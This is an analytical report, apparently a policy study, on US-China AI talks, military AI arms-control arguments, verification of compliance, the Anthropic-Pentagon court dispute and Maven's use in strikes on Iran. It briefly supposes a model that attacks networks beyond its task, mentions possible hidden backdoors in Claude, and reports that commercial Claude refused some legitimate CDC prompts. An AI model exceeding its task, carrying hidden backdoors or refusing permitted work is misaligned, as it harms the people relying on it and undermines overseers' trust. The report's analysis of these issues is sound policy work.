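The White House's phrase, "SI incidents", doesn't exclude military systems, so nothing public prevents either side from using the channel for a fault in one. Nothing requires them to, and neither government seems to have said publicly which incidents qualify.

The channel's origins suggest that it is mainly for civilian AI. Bessent runs a finance ministry, and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who created the dialogue with him, oversees economic policy. Domestic reporting as Triolo describes it would start with companies, whereas armed forces seldom report failures to civilian regulators. Armed forces also have stronger reasons to stay silent, since a rival warned that a targeting program had failed would learn when and how it was vulnerable.

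Sisson did include one kind of military system. She told VOA that both countries' leaders should be told quickly if an incident affected the systems that control nuclear weapons, or similarly critical infrastructure. Both governments would have a strong interest in sharing that information, because silence could lead to a nuclear launch. But her example covers only a small part of military AI, and she was describing what ought to happen, not a rule the governments had adopted.

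A civilian model in military use would be harder to classify. Suppose a bank and an American cyber unit both use an American company's model, and it develops a fault that makes it attack networks outside its task. The company's report about the bank would probably go through the channel, but the cyber unit could keep its own case secret, even though the cause and the danger to Chinese networks were the same. To cover both cases, the governments would have to define an incident by the harm it does abroad, regardless of who was using the system.

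Faults in military systems could be reported through the armed forces' own contacts instead, but those have been unreliable in crises. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and Beijing declined. A technical channel that officials use every month for minor civilian incidents might do better in a crisis, because the people on both ends would already know each other.

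### Why neither government offers to slow down

American officials openly refuse to slow down. Bessent described the AI race as separate from the understanding on military decisions and said of the race, "We must stay ahead." He called Chinese models dangerous, linked them to cyberattacks, and said the best defence was for American laboratories "to continue at the frontier". Trump's reasons are more about money and winning. He told Fox News that he would accept reasonable regulation, but not "if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". He said at the White House the next day that "whoever wins SI wins".

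In May, Bessent had also said the talks could happen because the United States was ahead in AI. If he is right, limiting what American companies build would weaken Washington's negotiating position, so his argument for the talks is also an argument against such limits.

China's refusal is less explicit. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted the two leaders' approaches in Shenzhen, where Xi sounded more willing to accept rules, as Chinese diplomats had at the UN Security Council in September. But Xinhua's account of the meeting contains no offer to slow Chinese developers or let outsiders examine their models.

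Chinese officials have not explained the omission as bluntly as Bessent explained his. McGuire thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. If so, Beijing would see a shared pause as an agreement to stay second. American chip controls make a pause even less attractive, because China would slow down while Washington kept restricting its computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule of 16 November, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Any Chinese offer to slow down would therefore probably come with a demand for the chip access that Washington has been tightening.

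### After 24 November

The White House said in September that the dialogue would next meet by November. The presidents' conversation in Shenzhen may have been meant as that meeting, but it is unclear whether technical officials also met. No AI session or agreement after 24 November seems to have been announced, though officials can meet without saying so.

Trade talks have moved faster than AI talks. In May, Trump and Xi also agreed to create a Board of Trade, which began work in late September. Its agriculture group held its first meeting in Beijing on 23–24 November, and China's commerce ministry published an account the next day, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The next obvious chance for progress on AI is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where The Straits Times expected Trump and Xi to meet for the fourth time that year.

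## What reasons do states give, and how well do they hold?

### Falling behind rivals

The reason military powers give most readily is that a state that limits its own AI gives an advantage to rivals that do not. Scott Bessent gave a short version when he said "We must stay ahead". The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, is a fuller official version. It accuses America's competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". It orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster to gain a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries".

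American planners had already applied this reasoning to weapons. In April 2026 the armed forces revised their targeting doctrine without announcing the change. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV, the new text includes a warning that faster warfare and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". If enemy software can find and strike a target within seconds, a force that waits for human approval may lose the exchange. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine therefore describes an option that American planners want to keep and that a treaty might prohibit.

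Drones cause an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. People steer many of those drones by remote control, so the figure is better evidence of the military value of cheap uncrewed weapons than of autonomous ones.

A simple game helps show what the fear of rivals does and does not justify. Two equally strong states each decide whether to build a new kind of military AI or hold back. The payoffs are invented, and each state prefers a higher number.

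| | The rival restrains | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| The state restrains | 3 for each | 0 for the state, 4 for the rival |
| The state builds | 4 for the state, 0 for the rival | 1 for each |

If the rival holds back, the state gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back too. If the rival builds, the state gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. Each state does better by building, whatever it expects the other to do, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

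The game supports the officials' claim that a state should not restrain itself alone, but it gives them no reason to refuse a bargain in which both sides restrain themselves, because each would gain 2. They can still reasonably doubt whether the rival would keep the bargain. Breaking Defense's *‘Not the right time’* reports that the US State Department raised this worry in 2023, fearing that a treaty would hobble legitimate uses of the technology only in countries that complied.

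Suppose the two states sign an agreement and one of them cheats. With probability *p* the other detects the cheating and builds too, which leaves the cheat with 1. Otherwise the cheat gets 4. On average, cheating pays

4(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 4 − 3*p*.

Keeping the agreement is worth 3 and cheating is worth 4 − 3*p*, where *p* is the chance of detection, so cheating is the worse choice when *p* is greater than one third. If the chance of detection is 20 per cent, cheating is worth 3.4 and the agreement will probably fail. If it is 50 per cent, cheating is worth 2.5 and the agreement should hold, even though inspectors would miss half of all violations.

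Talks that set no limits do not change these incentives. American and Chinese officials could compare methods of testing models every month for a year, and each country would still gain more by building than by holding back. Neither would have promised to hold back, so there would be no cheating to detect and no agreed response to it. Such talks might still help prepare for limits, for example if technical staff worked out what an inspector would need to see.

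The model leaves out some things that talks can change. An incident channel might prevent an accidental clash and so raise the payoff from 1 to 2 when both countries build. Both would then be better off even without a treaty. But a country caught cheating would also fall back only to 2, so the expected payoff from cheating would be 4 − 2*p*, and an agreement would need a detection rate above one half. Making an arms race safer can therefore make it harder to end. Slow detection can also make it harder to end, because a cheat may keep part of its lead for years after the other side finds out.

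The model also has only two states, and each chooses only once. Real governments choose again with every defence budget, which encourages restraint because a government that cheats this year may lose cooperation for the next decade. Other countries make restraint harder, since the United States and China might trust each other's inspectors and still worry about Russia.

The most doubtful number is the 4 for building alone, because it holds only if the weapons work. In June 2026 the American senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on American troops. He warned that foreign governments might restrict the use of bases or airspace after an incident, and that adversaries could cause one by manipulating "hastily fielded systems". Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous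 weapons because frontier AI is "simply not reliable enough", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He added that such weapons may prove critical to national defence.

If unreliable weapons cut the payoff of building alone from 4 to 2, a state that expected its rival to hold back would prefer to hold back too, even without inspections. The Pentagon counters that waiting is also risky. In a memo of 28 September 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. That argument is persuasive for a base under drone attack, but much less so for a weapon that searches for its own targets over a city, where a mistake could kill many people and a few months' delay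 might do little harm.

### Checking whether a rival complies

If an agreement holds only when violations are likely enough to be detected, a state can object that nobody knows how to detect forbidden military AI. This objection has a sound technical basis, and it is better than the general fear of falling behind because it is clear what would have to change.

Limits on military software are harder to verify than limits on missiles, because software can be changed quickly after inspectors leave. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet officials watched each other destroy a whole class of missiles, which neither country could have rebuilt overnight. But suppose inspectors confirm that a drone cannot fire until a soldier taps "approve". A technician could later load a version of the software that does not wait for the tap, then copy it to a thousand other drones the same afternoon. The camera,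 processor and explosive would be unchanged, so an inspector who looked only at the hardware would find nothing wrong.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the programs that combine sensor data, select targets and decide when to strike should count as a weapon system in their own right. If that is correct, an inspector who counted every drone in a country could still miss the part that makes them autonomous, because those programs may not be on the drones.

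Large AI models are easier to monitor, because training one takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check how such chips are used. One relies on security features built into the chips. Two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, which could help inspectors judge whether a data centre was doing the work its owner had declared. The other three depend on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers.

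Several weak checks can add up to a fairly strong one. Suppose each of the six methods has only a 10 per cent chance of catching a violation. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 per cent, which is above the one third needed in the game. That protection would disappear if a cheat found one trick that defeated all six, so the methods' independence matters as much as the quality of each.

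Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal has limits. Developers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies, the monitoring would need safeguards against abuse, and the methods apply only to work that uses thousands of high-end chips.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China track AI chips and limit the scale of training. They warn that new capabilities or development methods could make their scheme less effective. For instance, if developers learned to train a dangerous model with far fewer chips, they could use a site too small for anyone to notice. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

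This research is more useful for limits on frontier systems than for limits on weapons. A program that recognises one type of tank may need little computing power to train and only one small processor to run, so monitoring the largest data centres would not reveal it. The difficulty of verification is therefore a serious objection to banning particular weapon software, but a weaker one to limiting the training of the largest models, where the main obstacles are unfinished engineering and access to the sites.

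States sometimes accept rules that nobody can check. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system, and it seems to have held. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has none either, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it. The likely reason for the difference is that armies had other ways to do what blinding lasers could do, while Soviet leaders thought germ weapons were worth the risk. Governments that expect AI to decide future wars are probably closer to the Soviet case.

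A treaty could also restrict how armed forces use a weapon, with investigators looking for evidence after an attack. If it banned autonomous attacks on people in towns, investigators could examine the wreckage and interview witnesses. They could establish that a drone killed civilians, but not whether a soldier or a program had chosen the target. They would need the drone's records to determine that, and those records belong to the state under investigation.

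American officials have sometimes treated these verification problems as solvable. Mallory Stewart, then an assistant secretary of state, said in 2023 that AI itself could help to "solve complex verification challenges" in arms control, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023). Engineers also need to know what a rule says before they can design a way to verify compliance, so a government that will not negotiate until verification exists is asking them to design it for a rule that has not been agreed.

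### Secrecy

Armed forces have good reasons to hide how their AI works. The main American policy on autonomous weapons requires these weapons to work against enemies who adapt and use countermeasures. If testers found that a weapon mistook trucks with a certain painted pattern for ambulances, an enemy who read the test report could repaint its trucks to match within days. For similar reasons, the White House memorandum of June 2026 provides for a classified annex and lets officials classify methods for testing military AI.

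The Pentagon keeps much more than such weaknesses secret. In 2023 its officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through, or would go through, its special review for autonomous systems, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Little had changed by June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The Pentagon has also not released its April 2026 targeting doctrine, though it is unclassified, and NDTV reported that the public can read only a 2018 edition.

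Publishing a yearly count of weapons reviewed, approved and rejected would give an enemy almost no help in fooling a sensor. If few weapons go through the review, a yearly count might reveal a secret programme, but a total covering several years would largely solve that problem. In January 2023 the Department of Defense said it was committed to being "a transparent global leader" in this field, and publishing the total would be an easy way to support that claim.

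Secrecy is an even weaker reason to refuse negotiations. Diplomats don't need to see anybody's code to agree that operators must be able to switch a weapon off. Nuclear negotiators faced a similar problem, and their governments let inspectors count the warheads on a missile under covers that hid the shape of each one. Inspectors can't count software this way, so AI needs a different method. Baker and colleagues look for ways to monitor data centres while keeping the work confidential, although much of that technology also has yet to be built.

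Secrecy also makes verification harder, so the two reasons are connected. When a government complains that nobody can verify military AI, its own secrecy is part of the cause. In the game, if a state hides its programmes, its rival is less likely to catch it cheating. The rival then has good reason to doubt any promise of restraint and to hide its own programmes too.

### Existing law and national rules

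Some governments say new rules are unnecessary because international humanitarian law already governs every weapon. It forbids deliberate attacks on civilians and forbids weapons that cannot be aimed at a military target, whether or not they contain AI. Supporters add that better targeting could spare civilians, so a badly written ban might lead to more deaths. In May 2023 the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea submitted draft articles to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) that spelled out what existing law requires of autonomous weapons, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*.

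But governments read that law differently on the most important question, which is how much control a soldier must keep. Austria finds an implicit duty of human control in it, and the United States has denied that the duty exists. Conscientious military lawyers from the two countries could therefore examine the same drone and disagree about whether it may attack without a person in control.

The State Department used such disagreements to argue for delay. Its spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2023 that negotiations on a treaty were "likely to fail" because governments still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what the problem was. That was a fair point at the time, as China had proposed a narrow definition that covered only indiscriminate lethal weapons that had no human oversight and could not be stopped.

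This argument is weaker now that the Group of Governmental Experts, including the United States, has agreed on a description of the weapons. The draft protocol of November 2026 would mainly have codified existing law, but it would also have given supporters of the 2023 proposal much of the clarity they had asked for, in binding form. Its failure suggests that by then the opponents mainly objected to being bound.

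#### How a state reviews a new weapon

International law has a procedure for new technology. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires each member state to determine whether the law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts that weapon. The United States never joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules.

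A lawyer reviewing a drone that searches for armoured vehicles and attacks them by itself would first ask whether any treaty bans it. The next questions would be whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects, and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. The answers depend heavily on test results. If the drone picked the right vehicle in 98 per cent of desert trials, the lawyer would still have to judge how reliable it would be in a town full of tractors and school buses.

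Each state reviews the legality of its own weapons, and no outside body checks the result. States need not publish their reviews, and many have no regular procedure for conducting them. A review can stop an unlawful weapon if officials take it seriously, but other countries have to trust that they did.

#### The American directive

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is probably the most detailed public example of a national rule. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. Operators must have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off.

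Three senior officials must approve any non-exempt autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces receive it. If engineers later change the software so much that the weapon falls outside the earlier approval, the process starts again.

| Check | Who carries it out |
|---|---|
| Approval before development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
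| Approval before fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the same vice chairman |
| Legal review | The armed service that wants the weapon, with the department's general counsel coordinating where senior approval is needed |
| Testing | The armed service, with a separate testing office overseeing major programmes |

Everyone listed in the table works for the same department. An internal working group also advises on whether a weapon needs senior approval, according to Scharre (2023).

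Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior approvals, and neither do many supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks, probably including the Phalanx gun. The directive does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities, mines or anything that is not a weapon system. Software that only suggests targets to an officer may well fall into that last group, though CSIS would count it as part of a weapon.

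Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and does not cover early science and technology work, Breaking Defense reported. It regulates how officials make decisions, but they can still approve any system the law allows.

Critics find the central phrase too vague. Human Rights Watch's *Review 2023 US Policy Autonomy Weapons Systems* (2023) pointed out that neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version makes clear what level of human judgment is "appropriate" or who decides. A commentary from the Arms Control Association accepted that the new version tightened the requirements in some ways, but argued that clearer steps to approval also make autonomous weapons easier to develop. These effects are compatible, since a company that knows what it must prove will find it easier to invest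 in a weapon and may also build a safer one.

A national rule lasts only as long as the government wants it. In June 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. No updated text seems to have become public by early December. ExecutiveGov reported that Hegseth's September memo set a ten-day target for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons, counted from the day lawyers have the information they need. That may be enough time to review a device that fires a net, but it is very little for software that must tell a hostile drone from a medical one.

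Governments can also break or leave treaties, so the difference is one of degree. But a state cannot rewrite a treaty alone, and if it breaks one, the other members gain a legal claim against it. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association similarly told Breaking Defense that any state could endorse the principles of the American political declaration on military AI, which draw partly on the directive, and then "violate them with impunity".

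The June memorandum also weakens the American position by claiming that competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight. If so, those competitors' national rules are not sufficient, and the American directive does not protect American soldiers from Russian or Chinese weapons. Officials can resolve the contradiction by saying that those competitors would ignore a treaty too. But then their real objection is about compliance, and whether it holds depends more on verification than on the quality of American rules.

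### The claim that military AI belongs elsewhere

The last common reason is that military AI should be discussed in a different forum, and it is partly right. An official who writes hospital rules is poorly placed to judge a targeting system, whereas delegations in Geneva include people who know weapons and the laws of war. The EU's AI Act similarly leaves lethal force to international law. Most states seem to accept this division of labour. Bruun and colleagues report that most of the 96 states at informal consultations on autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025 still considered the CCW the most suitable forum for now.

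One test of a government's sincerity is whether it will negotiate in the forum it prefers. Britain and France do fairly well on conventional weapons, since both sponsored the UN's wider talks on military AI and have taken part in the Geneva discussions. Russia does badly, because it tells the General Assembly to leave autonomous weapons to the CCW's experts but refused in November 2026 to let the CCW negotiate.

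In 2023 the US State Department argued that a treaty on autonomous weapons would miss most of what could go wrong with military AI. Breaking Defense gave the example of an analysis program that mistakes a hospital for a military base. The department had a good argument for talks with a wider scope, but the United States stayed away when the UN held such talks in June 2026. A new administration had taken over by then, so the change may reflect a different policy more than bad faith. Even so, the United States now prefers a forum that covers only autonomous weapons and opposes the one where states could discuss the problem it had raised.

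Some subjects have no obvious place in the CCW talks in Geneva. Bruun and colleagues report that many participants in New York welcomed discussing police use of autonomous weapons and the risk that armed groups will acquire them. If a government refers the question of police drones to the CCW because they are weapons, and the CCW excludes it because no war is involved, nobody writes rules for them.

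Defenders of the CCW have one strong reply, that a treaty matters little if the states with the weapons stay out. In 2017 a majority of the General Assembly's members adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Russia and the United States might likewise never join a treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated without them. Still, the treaty banning anti-personnel mines changed the way many armies fight even though neither country joined, so a new agreement could still be useful without them.

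## Can civilian and military AI be kept apart?

Governments can discuss military AI in a separate forum only if someone can tell which AI is military. They could classify the system itself, as with a tank, or its use, as with a lorry that can carry bread or ammunition. Classifying systems no longer works for many of the most capable models, because soldiers and office workers use versions of the same ones. Classifying uses works better, but only for someone who can see how a system is being used.

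Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, is the best-documented example, largely because the company and the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) have fought over it in court. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a set of models dedicated to national security users. Appeals judges wrote in April 2026 that the department had used Claude "in connection with various military operations", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

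Anthropic reported that an Iran-linked adversary had also used Claude to try to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026). The adversary presumably used the commercial product, in which case both sides in one war were using models from the same company.

### Maven in the strikes on Iran

The Maven Smart System is command and intelligence software that the American company Palantir built for the armed forces. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven combined satellite images, drone footage, intercepted messages and more than 150 other sources, according to NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* (2026). The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, citing The Washington Post and The Guardian, reports that Maven suggested hundreds of targets,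 gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also recommended weapons, taking account of stocks and past performance, and assessed the legal grounds for each strike.

Claude's share of this work is unclear. NDTV writes that Palantir built Maven on Claude, but it also traces Maven to a 2017 Pentagon programme, years before Claude existed. The Decoder more plausibly describes Claude as one component of Maven. Neither account separates Claude's role from that of older software, so neither shows how many targets a commercial model proposed.

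The military says American officers made the final decisions. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command, said the technology "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster", NDTV reported. The campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, which explains why critics doubt that people examined each one closely. But the average does not show how long anyone spent on a strike, because many officers work at once and planners had probably prepared some targets beforehand.

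The worst reported error, if it was one, came on the first day, when a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, near what appeared to be a military barracks. Iranian state media said 165 people died, a figure that outsiders could not verify, and the American military said it was looking into the reports. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. That opinion is informed, but it does not establish that Maven proposed the target. The cause is also harder to trace than that of any other reported error, because a bad coordinate, an outdated map or a hurried officer could have produced the same result.

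### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic gave the American military looser terms than the public. The military's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two bans, arguing that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably.

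Pete Hegseth met Anthropic on 24 February 2026 and gave it three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage American systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. The district court pointed out that the first threat treats the company as a danger and the second as essential.

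On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave departments that depended on them up to six months to do so. The bombing of Iran began the next day, while Claude was still part of Maven.

The two sides disagree about how much control Anthropic wanted. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, wrote that the company had claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits if the department phoned for permission. The court found no evidence that the company had sought control over operations beyond the limits themselves. It also found that Anthropic could not see the military's prompts and could not change or shut down a model once the department had it.

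Two courts then reached different results under different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon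 designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The Pentagon may therefore remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in work for the department. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

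The Washington judges relied on Anthropic's own statement that it "encodes restrictions into Claude", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This is compatible with the California finding, because a company may be unable to access a model after delivery and still have trained it to refuse certain requests. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

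If governments agreed in a civilian forum that developers must train models to refuse help with certain cyberattacks, military cyber units might still receive models that refuse, even if the agreement exempted those units. The developer could train a second version without the refusals, much as Anthropic gives national security users their own models, but that would cost money and the developer may not want to. A military power therefore has a practical reason to resist limits on frontier models even when an agreement expressly exempts its armed forces.

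### Defence in the EU's Apply AI strategy

The European Union exempts military systems from its AI Act, but it now promotes civilian and military AI in one programme. The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) lists defence alongside sectors such as healthcare, robotics and manufacturing. It promises faster development of AI for battlefield awareness and for command and control, with money from the European Defence Fund. It also promises highly secure computing centres for training defence and space models, and incentives for "dual use" systems that would protect borders and critical infrastructure.

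Bruun and colleagues call the strategy's inclusion of defence a departure from the EU's traditional separation of military from civilian AI governance. It is a departure in industrial policy, because the Commission writes of an expectation that frontier models can "deliver strategic and military superiority" and so does not treat them as purely civilian technology. But the strategy does not regulate anyone, and the AI Act's exemption for military systems still applies.

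### Risks that cross the line

Four risks can pass between civilian and military users. The table shows what talks or regulators confined to civilian AI could do about each.

| Risk | Could a civilian process detect it? | Could a civilian process address it? |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in a model that both sectors use | Yes, if civilian use triggers it | It can press the developer for a better model, but cannot make an army adopt it |
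| Theft of a model | At the company, but not on a military network | It can set security duties for companies |
| Cyber capability from a civilian laboratory | Yes, by testing | It can restrict public access, but not military use |
| Faster decisions in a crisis | Hardly at all | No |

Rare faults are easier to find in civilian use because there are so many users. Suppose a model gives a made-up location once in every 100,000 answers. If civilians ask it 10 million questions a day, the fault appears about 100 times daily and somebody will probably report it. A military headquarters that asks 1,000 questions a day would see it about once every 100 days, perhaps while choosing a target. Faults triggered only by military data, such as misreading radar images, would never appear in civilian use.

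Fixes reach the military slowly, and developers may never learn of faults the military finds. According to the California court, Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software and must train a replacement model. The department and its cloud providers then test the new model before using it. Claude Gov records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see them. If soldiers find a dangerous fault that also affects the AI used in hospitals, the hospitals will hear of it only if the military chooses to disclose it.

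A developer's contracts and live monitoring don't constrain someone who steals its model. A model is a large file of numbers, and a thief who copies it can run it anywhere with enough chips. The thief can also search the copy in private for tricks that might fool a related military version. Civilian rules can reduce this danger by requiring developers to protect their models, as the EU's AI Act already does for the most capable ones, but they don't apply to copies on classified networks. If spies stole an Anthropic model from such a network, Anthropic could not switch off the stolen copy and might never learn of the theft.

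Civilian testers can measure cyber capability better than any other risk. Bruun and colleagues report that the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models directs developers to assess four dangers by default: offensive cyber capability, help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. By January 2026, most large American developers had signed at least the safety chapter, but Meta had refused and no Chinese company had signed.

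A test can show what a model can do, but not who will use it or why. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would deploy Mythos for defensive work, and the court order cites news reports that the National Security Agency began using it around the same time. The agency both protects American networks and spies on foreign ones. A civilian regulator could delay the public release of such a model, but it would have no authority to ask which foreign networks an intelligence agency had tried it on.

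Faster decisions can be dangerous even when the model works as designed. NDTV reports that the time from finding a target to striking it once stretched to 72 hours and fell to a few hours in Iran. If a false report that a missile battery is about to fire were corrected six hours later, the correction would arrive in time to stop a strike that took 72 hours, but not one that took three. The software may have processed the false report as its designers intended, in which case a civilian test would have passed it.

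Faster analysis could also give officers more time to think, but commanders can instead use that time to strike more targets. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that militaries currently use these AI systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. David Leslie of Queen Mary University of London warned of "cognitive off-loading", in which people feel detached from a strike because a machine did the thinking, The Decoder reported. Civilian researchers could study the same habit among doctors, but they could not see how long officers at a military headquarters have to object. The US-China incident channel would help in a crisis only if leaders waited long enough to use it.

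### The case for separate rules

Defenders of the separation can argue that civilian and military AI do not need the same rules just because they share a technology. A bakery and an army can use the same model of lorry under different rules. Bruun and colleagues report that many governments took this view in their submissions to UN Secretary-General António Guterres, asking for military AI rules based on how forces apply the technology rather than on the technology itself.

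Anthropic's contract terms suggest that people can write rules separating some military uses of AI from others. The terms permitted the use of Claude for cyberattacks but forbade its use for autonomous killing. In the exchanges the California court describes, the two sides mainly disagreed about who should decide, not whether the uses could be told apart. But Anthropic could not see what the department did with Claude, so it depended on the department's word. An international rule on uses would have the same weakness unless someone outside the armed forces could check compliance.

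Armed forces review the legality of weapons and also test what they buy. The department tests each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real tasks and compares its answers with those of people. The method is sensible, and military testers know far more about targeting than a civilian institute does. But the department's own argument in court casts doubt on how much this testing can catch. Michael warned that Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors", which implies that testing might miss them. The government later conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the same doubt applies to models from whichever supplier replaces Anthropic.

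Outsiders also cannot learn from military tests what happens in the field. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early American uses of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that they reduced harm. Civilian harm rose when the technology arrived, though the timing does not prove that AI caused the rise. It is still a reason to want evidence from someone other than the military using the AI.

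The strongest argument for civilian-only talks is that improving civilian models also improves military ones. Anthropic trains Claude to follow human intentions more reliably, and some of that protection carries over to Claude Gov. But safeguards in the commercial version can intervene during a harmful exchange, while the monitoring in Claude Gov only records scores. A civilian standard might therefore make the model inside Maven less likely to invent a coordinate, but it could not require an officer to check the coordinate before a strike.

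## How does a major power's refusal affect its allies?

When the United States declines to sign a text on military AI, its allies have to decide whether to accept commitments that their most powerful partner has refused. Their choices are visible at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, where each government decides for itself whether to endorse the closing text and none can veto it. At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, the United States withheld its endorsement for the first time, but most of its NATO allies signed.

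### Three summits

| Summit | States attending | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 80 | About 60 | Yes | Almost certainly yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | More than 90 | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 85 | 35 on the day, 45 later | No | No |

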